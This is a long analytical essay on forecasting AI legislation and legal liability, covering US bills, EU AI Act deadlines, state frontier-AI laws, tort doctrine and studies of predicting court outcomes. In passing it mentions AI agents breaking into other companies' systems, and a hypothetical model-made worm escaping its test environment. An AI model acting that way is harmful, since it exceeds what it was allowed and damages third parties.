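Law firms expect Congress to be busy with AI but to pass few laws. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, that bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chance of passing, and that many other proposals may fail before the 2028 elections. WilmerHale considers a broad federal override of state AI laws unlikely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that Congress might restrict chip exports before the new members arrive. None of the firms gives a probability, so nobody will be able to score their forecasts. They also sell compliance advice, which gives them a reason to make new rules sound close.

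Two bills on the safety of frontier models have a better chance than most of getting enough votes, because each has sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) correctly forecast in September that Congress was unlikely to pass anything substantial before the elections.

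The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much harder to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress but gave no probability. The Senate and House versions were still in committee after the elections, when one of the bill's House sponsors called on Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda from the first day (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

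If the new House has a 30% chance of passing the bill, the Senate then has a 10% chance of finding 60 votes, and the president then has a 10% chance of signing, the bill has a 0.3% chance of becoming law. These are guesses, and the last one is probably too low because it should assume that 60 senators have already voted for a ban. Something, most likely a disaster, would have had to happen to produce those votes, and it would have affected the president too. Raising the president's chance of signing to 40% gives 1.2%, which is still small. Developers have more reason to worry about parts of the bill turning up elsewhere. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

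The few public forecasts made before the midterm elections are already out of date. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the federal government would require safety checks for AI models by 20 January 2029, whether through a law, a regulation or an executive order. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace, and Democrats have taken Congress. These are reasons to raise the estimate. Trump's resistance is a reason not to, although in September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with the companies that leaves room for later regulation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. WPXI found no consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

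Even a 25% chance of passage is enough to justify inexpensive preparation, and several of the competing bills would impose similar requirements. WilmerHale advises companies to build their compliance programmes around common elements such as risk assessments and incident reporting, and to test their systems against the leading proposals before any of them passes. A log of safety incidents would be useful under the FRONTIER Act, under the state laws already in force, and in a congressional hearing if no bill passes.

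## Predicting what an AI law will require and when it will bind

After the European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, it was easy to predict that the EU would probably pass one. But OpenAI could have predicted little about its own duties under that law, because the proposal had no rules written for general-purpose models. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter of them.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

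The Commission had based its proposal on how AI is used, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. This approach works badly for a model used in thousands of different products. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Uuk leads European policy, pointed out the gap in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

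Lawmakers changed their minds several times about how to fill the gap. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a log of the negotiations, records most of these steps:

| Date | Text | Meaning for model developers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No rules of their own |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft for the member states | Exempt |
| 2022 | French draft | Some of the duties for high-risk systems |
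| December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Duties that the Commission would define later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | A separate set of rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, stricter ones above 10²⁵ operations |

A developer that relied on the Slovenian draft would have planned for no duties. By December 2023 the main duties were clear. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. France still thought the 10²⁵ threshold was too low, and *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes uncertainty that lasted until the member states' vote on 2 February 2024. The duties began on 2 August 2025, so a developer that started work after the December deal had about 20 months, about the same time Anthropic spent on ASL-3.

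The Act left the finer detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply. The final version came out much later, on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. Nearly a thousand participants had helped to draft it, so companies that took part already had a good idea of what it would contain.

The duties take effect in stages. They applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

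### The deadlines that moved in 2026

The dates for general-purpose models held, but those for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, did not. The Commission proposed to postpone them on 19 November 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026). The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were ready. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards exist by then, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out.

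The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, a company that had stopped preparing was relying on the EU to finish amending the law in time.

The table compares the original dates in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* with the current dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

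| Duty | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
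| High-risk products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the high-risk rules to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. A developer could have watched for both. But late supporting documents are not a reliable sign that a law will be delayed. The Code of Practice came out only three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply, and those rules still applied on schedule.

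The regulation is described in its title as a simplification, but it also adds bans on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. The bans can cover an ordinary image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A company that expected the amendments only to loosen requirements would have missed a new duty to build safeguards, which had to be in place less than five months after the regulation was signed.

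### Notice periods compared

The table counts the days from a governor's signature, or from the date of an EU regulation, to the day the duties apply.

| Law | Adopted | Applies from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 days |
| EU, new bans on sexual images | 8 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 147 days |
| Illinois, registration of large developers | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 179 days |
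| Colorado, replacement law | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 232 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, final text | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 280 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, first signature | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 378 days |
| EU, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 415 days |
| Illinois, safety frameworks and audits | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 544 days |
| EU, fines for model providers | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 780 days |
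| EU, high-risk uses, as amended | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 1,267 days |

ASL-3 took roughly 600 days, longer than every notice period in the table except the last two, but most of these laws require something easier. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a standard for the safeguards to meet. For a company that already had a framework, 94 days' notice was probably enough.

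The starting date was also easy to predict. GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains that most Californian bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, and every state date in the table is a 1 January. In the spring of 2025, a developer could therefore have predicted the exact day SB 53 would start if it passed that year. Developers can also expect short notice under this rule, because a bill that passes in September takes effect about three months later.

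New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, was harder to predict. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and for a while even lawyers disagreed about when it would take effect. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, told companies to prepare for a date in 2026, while JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave 1 July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the correct date, 1 January 2027, within weeks of the signing, but said only that this "appears" to be the date.

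Illinois requires large AI developers to register by January 2027, and to have a public framework and an annual independent audit starting a year later, according to Mondaq. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Few people are likely to meet both conditions, so a developer that starts looking for an auditor in late 2027 may have trouble finding one.

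### What carried over from a failed bill

The vetoed SB 1047 looks like an obvious template for forecasting SB 53 because the same senator wrote both bills. The comparison below draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
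| Safety plan | In place before training | Published framework |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Risk assessment published at release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
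| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster who used SB 1047 to predict California's later AI law, SB 53, would have correctly predicted most of the subjects it covers but overestimated how strict most of its provisions would be. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

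The June 2025 report from Newsom's working group was a better guide. It recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that it hardly discussed legal liability. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then changed the bill to match the report. A developer that read the report had more than six months before the law took effect, but could not have known the final revenue threshold or maximum penalty. Later amendments raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

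SB 53 in turn became a template for other states. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law uses California's revenue threshold and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois chose the same threshold and penalty caps. From late 2025, a developer could therefore have forecast the next state's law fairly well by starting from California's.

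Such a forecast would still have missed the provisions that came back. Illinois requires the annual audits that California dropped, and it sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as SB 1047. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress would revive the shutdown requirement. New York's law could also change without a new vote, because the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules under it.

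### Laws and orders that someone reversed

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in 2024. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and it bound both the developers of those systems and the businesses that used them. According to LexBlog, Polis invited the legislature to revise the law when he signed it. In August 2025, the legislature delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

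On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, arguing that it forced developers to build the state's opinions into their products. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and also argued that the law made developers discriminate (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Three days later a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the stay because a rewrite of the law was coming, and Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

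Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law about transparency and consumer rights that starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. The law's content isn't final either, because the attorney general has to write rules before it takes effect, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

Shortly before the stay, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) advised employers to prepare as though the old law would start on 30 June. By June, Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) said that anyone who had done so had been "preparing for the wrong thing". That is true, but Proskauer's advice was still reasonable when it was given. Suppose that preparation costs 10, that a company caught unprepared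 by the old law loses 100 in all, and that the replacement requires only 70% of the same work. A company that prepares pays 10 whichever law takes effect, while one that waits pays 100 under the old law and 7 under the replacement. Preparing is cheaper on average if the old law has more than about a 3% chance of taking effect, and in mid-April the chance was surely higher.

A company that prepares early for a law can reuse more of its work if the law is delayed than if it is rewritten. After the EU's delay, companies that had prepared early for the high-risk rules had mostly just spent money sooner than necessary. Colorado's rewrite removed some of the duties that companies had already worked to meet, such as annual impact assessments.

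Presidents can act faster than legislatures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The threshold outlasted the order because California used the same number in both of its bills.

Trump's December 2025 order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, was a useful warning for anyone preparing for those laws. The department joined the Colorado case four and a half months later. The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 came with no notice period. A developer is unlikely to be able to predict when such an order will come, but it can prepare for that type of order, for example by building a way to check users' nationality.

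### What Anthropic expected of governments

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework relied on an informal forecast about governments. The company specified safeguards for the lower capability thresholds but left those for the higher ones largely undefined, expecting that some would be too difficult for any company to build alone. It hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the dangers clearly and governments would help.

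Anthropic had hoped that regulation would advance faster than it did. In February 2026 it concluded that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly". By its account, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level. It gave this political climate as one of three reasons for restructuring its safety framework, along with ambiguous evidence about risk and the difficulty of meeting the framework's higher requirements alone.

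Anthropic gave its original hope neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It was partly right, since California, New York and the EU had all acted by then. But they required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and did not provide the help with security that Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic also came to doubt the mechanism it had counted on, writing that governments do not automatically engage as AI grows more capable or crosses particular thresholds.

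Events later in 2026 fit that revised view fairly well. The June export controls followed the discovery of one way around a model's safeguards, not a general judgment that AI had become too capable. If incidents prompt governments to act more than test results do, a developer forecasting regulation should pay attention to what might go wrong in public, including at its competitors. This lesson is tentative because it rests on very few cases.

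### How developers shape the laws they forecast

Developers can change the laws they are trying to forecast, most obviously by lobbying. Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 165 companies and organisations opposed it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Some objected to real flaws in early drafts, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* found that opponents also made false claims, for example about how far the shutdown requirement reached. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed that bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for audits from 2030 and made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.

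Lobbying doesn't always work. In 2022 ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, and the US government warned that the planned duties would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. The EU included general-purpose models anyway, though it gave open-source developers lighter duties.

Developers also influence the law by writing documents that legislators can use. Anthropic hoped from the start that safety frameworks like its own would inform legislation, and it credits the principles behind them with helping to shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The text of SB 53 supports this, stating that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law then makes them compulsory because not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail.

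One reading is that this is good foresight. Developers know more than legislators about what their models can do and which safeguards are practical. A company that works out sensible rules early and tries them on itself gives legislators something tested to build on. It also has less to do when a law comes. Anthropic had published its first framework 27 months before SB 53 took effect, so the 94-day notice period hardly mattered to it. After the 2024 veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable", according to his office. SB 53 changed that by turning promises into duties, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty.

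A less flattering explanation is self-interest. A law modelled on what the leading companies already do requires little change from them, while any rival without a framework has to catch up. Such a law may also head off a stricter one. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and a developer that wants to weaken them only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On this view, Anthropic, which supported the bill, was helping to write rules it already knew it could meet.

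The evidence doesn't rule out either reading, and both could be true of the same company. Several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 or wanted further changes even after legislators narrowed it, which is hard to explain if the whole industry saw it as an easy way to avoid regulation. But the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

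A developer's influence over a law matters more than its motive when judging its forecasts. Correctly predicting a law it helped to shape is weak evidence that it can predict laws that others write. In Colorado, xAI had an even more direct way to affect the outcome, because it could sue to lower the chance that the law would take effect. A rival forecasting the same law had to guess whether xAI would sue.

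## Predicting who will be liable for harm done by AI

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of books to build a library for its AI work. About three years after the last download, in June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that keeping a pirated library was not. Congress had not changed copyright law in the meantime. Anthropic then settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion.

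SB 53 gave companies only 94 days to prepare, but a court that settles an open legal question normally applies its answer immediately, to the case before it. Each US state has its own tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them. Tort law comes mostly from court decisions, so developers can't follow most changes to it through legislative committees. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that judges, juries and legal scholars built America's strict rules on defective products largely without a vote by any legislature.

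### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence law, a developer has to pay if its failure to take reasonable care foreseeably harmed someone. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) says courts consider the foreseeable risks, how serious the harm could be, and the burden of adequate safeguards. These are roughly the *p*, *L* and *C* of the cost-loss rule, and the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as the same comparison in 1947. In negligence, *L* also includes other people's losses, so a developer that skips a safeguard can be careless even if it would have lost nothing itself.

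Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but noted that courts rarely add activities to the list and usually don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold.

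Product liability covers defective products and combines strict liability with negligence. For a design flaw, many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. These rules apply to an AI developer only if its model counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Two years later, Ramakrishnan found in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court had clearly settled the question, and that ordinary negligence was still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers.

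Negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and concludes that under existing negligence law the customer could probably recover nothing from anyone. If the same carelessness led to a physical injury, the developer could owe millions. So a developer forecasting its liability has to predict the type of harm as well as its likelihood.

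### When a forecast becomes evidence

Negligence depends on what was foreseeable, so a developer that has published a warning about a danger will struggle to persuade a jury that nobody could have foreseen it. This matters most when a criminal misuses a model, because courts now tend to excuse a company from liability for a third party's misuse if that misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgement of the risk, make serious misuse look foreseeable.

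If a criminal used an OpenAI model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital's lawyers would surely quote the warnings about cyberattacks that OpenAI gave in April and December 2025.

Ramakrishnan supports this reading and adds that records of risk testing can help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. But the same records can help the defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the family of a teenager who died by suicide, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A forecast of harm is good evidence of care if the company responded with a proportionate safeguard, but dangerous to the company if it did nothing.

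A developer that candidly forecasts a harm isn't certain to be liable for it, because courts apply the idea of foreseeability flexibly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay for it. Some courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that everyone could foresee. States may well disagree about AI in the same way.

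Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law fails when nobody could have predicted the harm, because a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be careless. Courts already accept a version of this argument for medicines, where a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. The developers all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. This is decent support for Ramakrishnan's reply, though few of these cases have got far enough to test it.

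Lawyers may tell developers to stop looking for dangers, which Ramakrishnan regards as a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. But staying ignorant also has legal risks. Courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, and safety frameworks are now common practice and, for large developers in California, a legal duty. Breaking the rules makes a plaintiff's case much easier, though following them is usually not a complete defence.

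### How well people and models predict courts

In the best-known test of legal forecasting, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, compared a statistical model with 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for the justices. Before each hearing in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2002, the model and the experts predicted whether the court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kind of parties were involved, and was trained on 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. The experts could use any information they liked.

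The model predicted 75% of 68 cases correctly and the experts 59%. For the votes of individual justices, the figures were about 67% and 68%. The model did better on case outcomes mainly because it was better at predicting the votes of Justice O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. The experts did better in technical cases about court procedure, where the outcome probably depended on details that weren't among the model's inputs. There were only eight of those cases, but they seem closer to the open questions in AI liability than the court's ideological disputes do.

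The model also had an unusually stable court to learn from. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes another model that could cope with changes of justices. They tested it on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision, and it was right 70.2% of the time. By their own counts, always guessing "affirm" would have been right in about 60% of cases, and over the most recent century their model beat a well-chosen simple rule by only about five percentage points.

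In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 ordinary civil cases from 12 states. Each time someone filed a document, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61% of the time, against 45% for always guessing a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it did so for only one document in twenty. Among cases of the same length, the forecasts didn't become more certain as more documents were filed. Waiting for more filings may therefore improve a developer's forecast less than it hopes.

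Lawyers are overconfident even about cases they know well. For *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers what minimum outcome they would consider a win in an upcoming trial, and how likely they were to achieve it. Their average estimate was 64%, but they succeeded 57% of the time. Those who were 86–100% confident succeeded in only 70% of cases, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Experience didn't help, and neither did asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail.

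The results for each side are more encouraging for AI companies, which are usually defendants. Lawyers for civil defendants expected to succeed 65% of the time and did so 63% of the time. Lawyers for plaintiffs were just as confident but succeeded only 52% of the time. A developer still has reason to be careful with its lawyers' recollections, because when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues followed up, 66% of all the lawyers believed they had met their goal, nine percentage points more than had actually done so.

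Newer language models have caught up with people on some of these tasks. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained one on fifteen years of Supreme Court documents and hearings. It correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the 2024–25 term, compared with 76% for a large online crowd, a difference of about four cases in a term of 70. The crowd was better at predicting individual votes. The next year, the Civitas Institute reports, players on the prediction site FantasySCOTUS collectively got almost 95% right, so results from any single term deserve some caution.

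*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on every case argued in the 2025–26 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from knowing the justices' usual politics. The models expected too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court went on to decide on narrow technical grounds. A first ruling on AI could easily rest on similarly narrow grounds.

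As with bills, a language model's training data may already include the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that gave a woman no chance of winning a 2018 appeal over disability benefits. She did lose, but all five claims behind the forecast described the court's decision.

### Questions that no court has answered

These studies are a poor guide to whether a developer will be liable for a new kind of harm. Lera and colleagues found that the best predictor was how similar earlier cases had ended, and the first lawsuit of its kind has no similar earlier cases. Tort cases were the most predictable in their data, but many of those were probably routine claims. Disputes with a company on either side, or over intellectual property, were harder to predict.

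A developer also needs to predict the legal rule a court will announce, not just who will win. Martin and colleagues point out that lawyers care at least as much about the rule as about the result. For example, a company could win because the plaintiff failed to prove what caused the injury, while the judge rules that AI models are products. That ruling would be a serious problem for the company in many later cases.

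Courts make new liability rules slowly, because the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Each settlement costs money and leaves the legal question open for everyone else. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that claims that do reach judgment can take years or even decades.

Legal scholarship can give much earlier warning, but most proposals in law journals never become law. In 1944 a California judge, Roger Traynor, argued in a separate opinion that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even without proof of carelessness. The state's Supreme Court adopted that rule in 1963. Ramakrishnan now proposes that when an AI model plainly malfunctions, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. This proposal needs only a judge to accept it, and a developer can work out with little effort what it would owe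 if one did.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

The first big test of liability concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to go ahead, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. Ramakrishnan reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones, so no jury or appeals court decided the main questions.

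Two forecasts made before the Florida ruling got the general direction right, though neither gave a probability or a date. A year before the ruling, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that many courts would probably hear suits against AI developers. They also saw a real possibility that some courts would treat AI as a product, even though most had not treated software as one. While the case was pending, Hyperdimensional warned that AI companies were underestimating the danger and that AI might well end software's long escape from liability. A forecast based on software's record would have been less accurate, because software makers had mostly avoided liability by having customers waive it in contracts.

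The Florida ruling was of limited use as a warning to other companies. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued three months after it, in August 2025, and seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November. But the Raines' son had died in April, so changing ChatGPT on the day of the ruling would have been too late for that case. To act in time, a developer would have had to respond to the lawsuit against Character.AI, or to the death that led to it, while the legal outcome was still uncertain.

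In one of their 2024 scenarios, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers testing a model's hacking skills when a computer worm it had made escaped the test environment and damaged machines around the world. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 were a milder version of this accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues also thought the developer could plausibly be liable for careless development, but only a court can decide whether they were right about that.

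### The lawsuits over training data

A company can correctly predict how a court will rule on one legal question and still misjudge how much it will owe. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on whether training on copyrighted books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. One of them warned that such training would often be illegal in other circumstances. Anthropic won on the training question but still had to pay over its library of pirated books, so a forecast that training was probably fair use would have been correct but of little help in estimating that payment.

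ROSS Intelligence used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The trial judge first left the question of fair use to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind and ruled against ROSS in February 2025. An appeals court agreed in September 2026, more than six years after the lawsuit began. Since the judge himself could not tell in 2023 how he would rule in 2025, others should not be very confident in predicting such rulings either. The appeals court also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle the question for chatbot developers.

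### Statutes that settle part of the question

Legislatures can remove some of this uncertainty. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and it has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Developers no longer have to guess how a California judge would treat that argument, but they still have to guess what "reasonable care" means.

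Other proposals differ widely in what they would cost developers. Ramakrishnan lists a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for products, and a Florida bill that would allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation by a companion chatbot's operator. Under a 2025 Rhode Island bill, according to AI Frontiers, even a careful developer could have had to pay for harm its model did to people who weren't using it, if the same behaviour by a human would have been negligent or intentional. California's SB 813, by contrast, offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met external safety standards.

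Most such bills fail, as most bills do. Hyperdimensional concluded too soon that negligence rules much broader than SB 1047's were well on their way to becoming law across the country. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed deal mainly with transparency.

In Europe, a company that followed only the headlines could have made the opposite mistake. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault. But the EU had already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and lets a court presume that a product is defective if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect. Hyperdimensional describes Europe's new software rules as not covering AI, which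 seems to confuse the two directives. The revised rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so companies had more than two years' notice, far more than any court would have given them.

### Damage larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a careful company may not have to pay at all. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance, without precautions, of causing a catastrophe that does $200 billion in damage.

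The table shows the cost of each set of precautions plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars. The last column applies if a court would excuse a developer that took at least the advanced precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for developer, strict liability | Total for developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
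| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

Society does best with comprehensive precautions. Under strict liability, the developer saves the most money by taking only basic precautions, and under negligence by going one step further. This supports Ramakrishnan, but he also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to take comprehensive precautions, which his own figures make doubtful. Once it has taken basic precautions, the developer can save at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, by escaping liability, but comprehensive precautions cost $190 million more than basic ones. If courts excused only a developer that had taken comprehensive precautions, it would be cheaper to take only the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

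Even if a developer could forecast the law perfectly, its expected legal bill would be a bad measure of how much it should spend on preventing the largest disasters. Hyperdimensional, which generally urges caution about regulation, also finds that liability gives managers only a weak reason to prepare for catastrophes.

### Insurance as a forecast with a price

An insurer has to turn all this uncertainty into a number. It starts with frequency, the share of customers who make a claim each year, and severity, the average cost of a claim:

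expected loss per customer = frequency × severity

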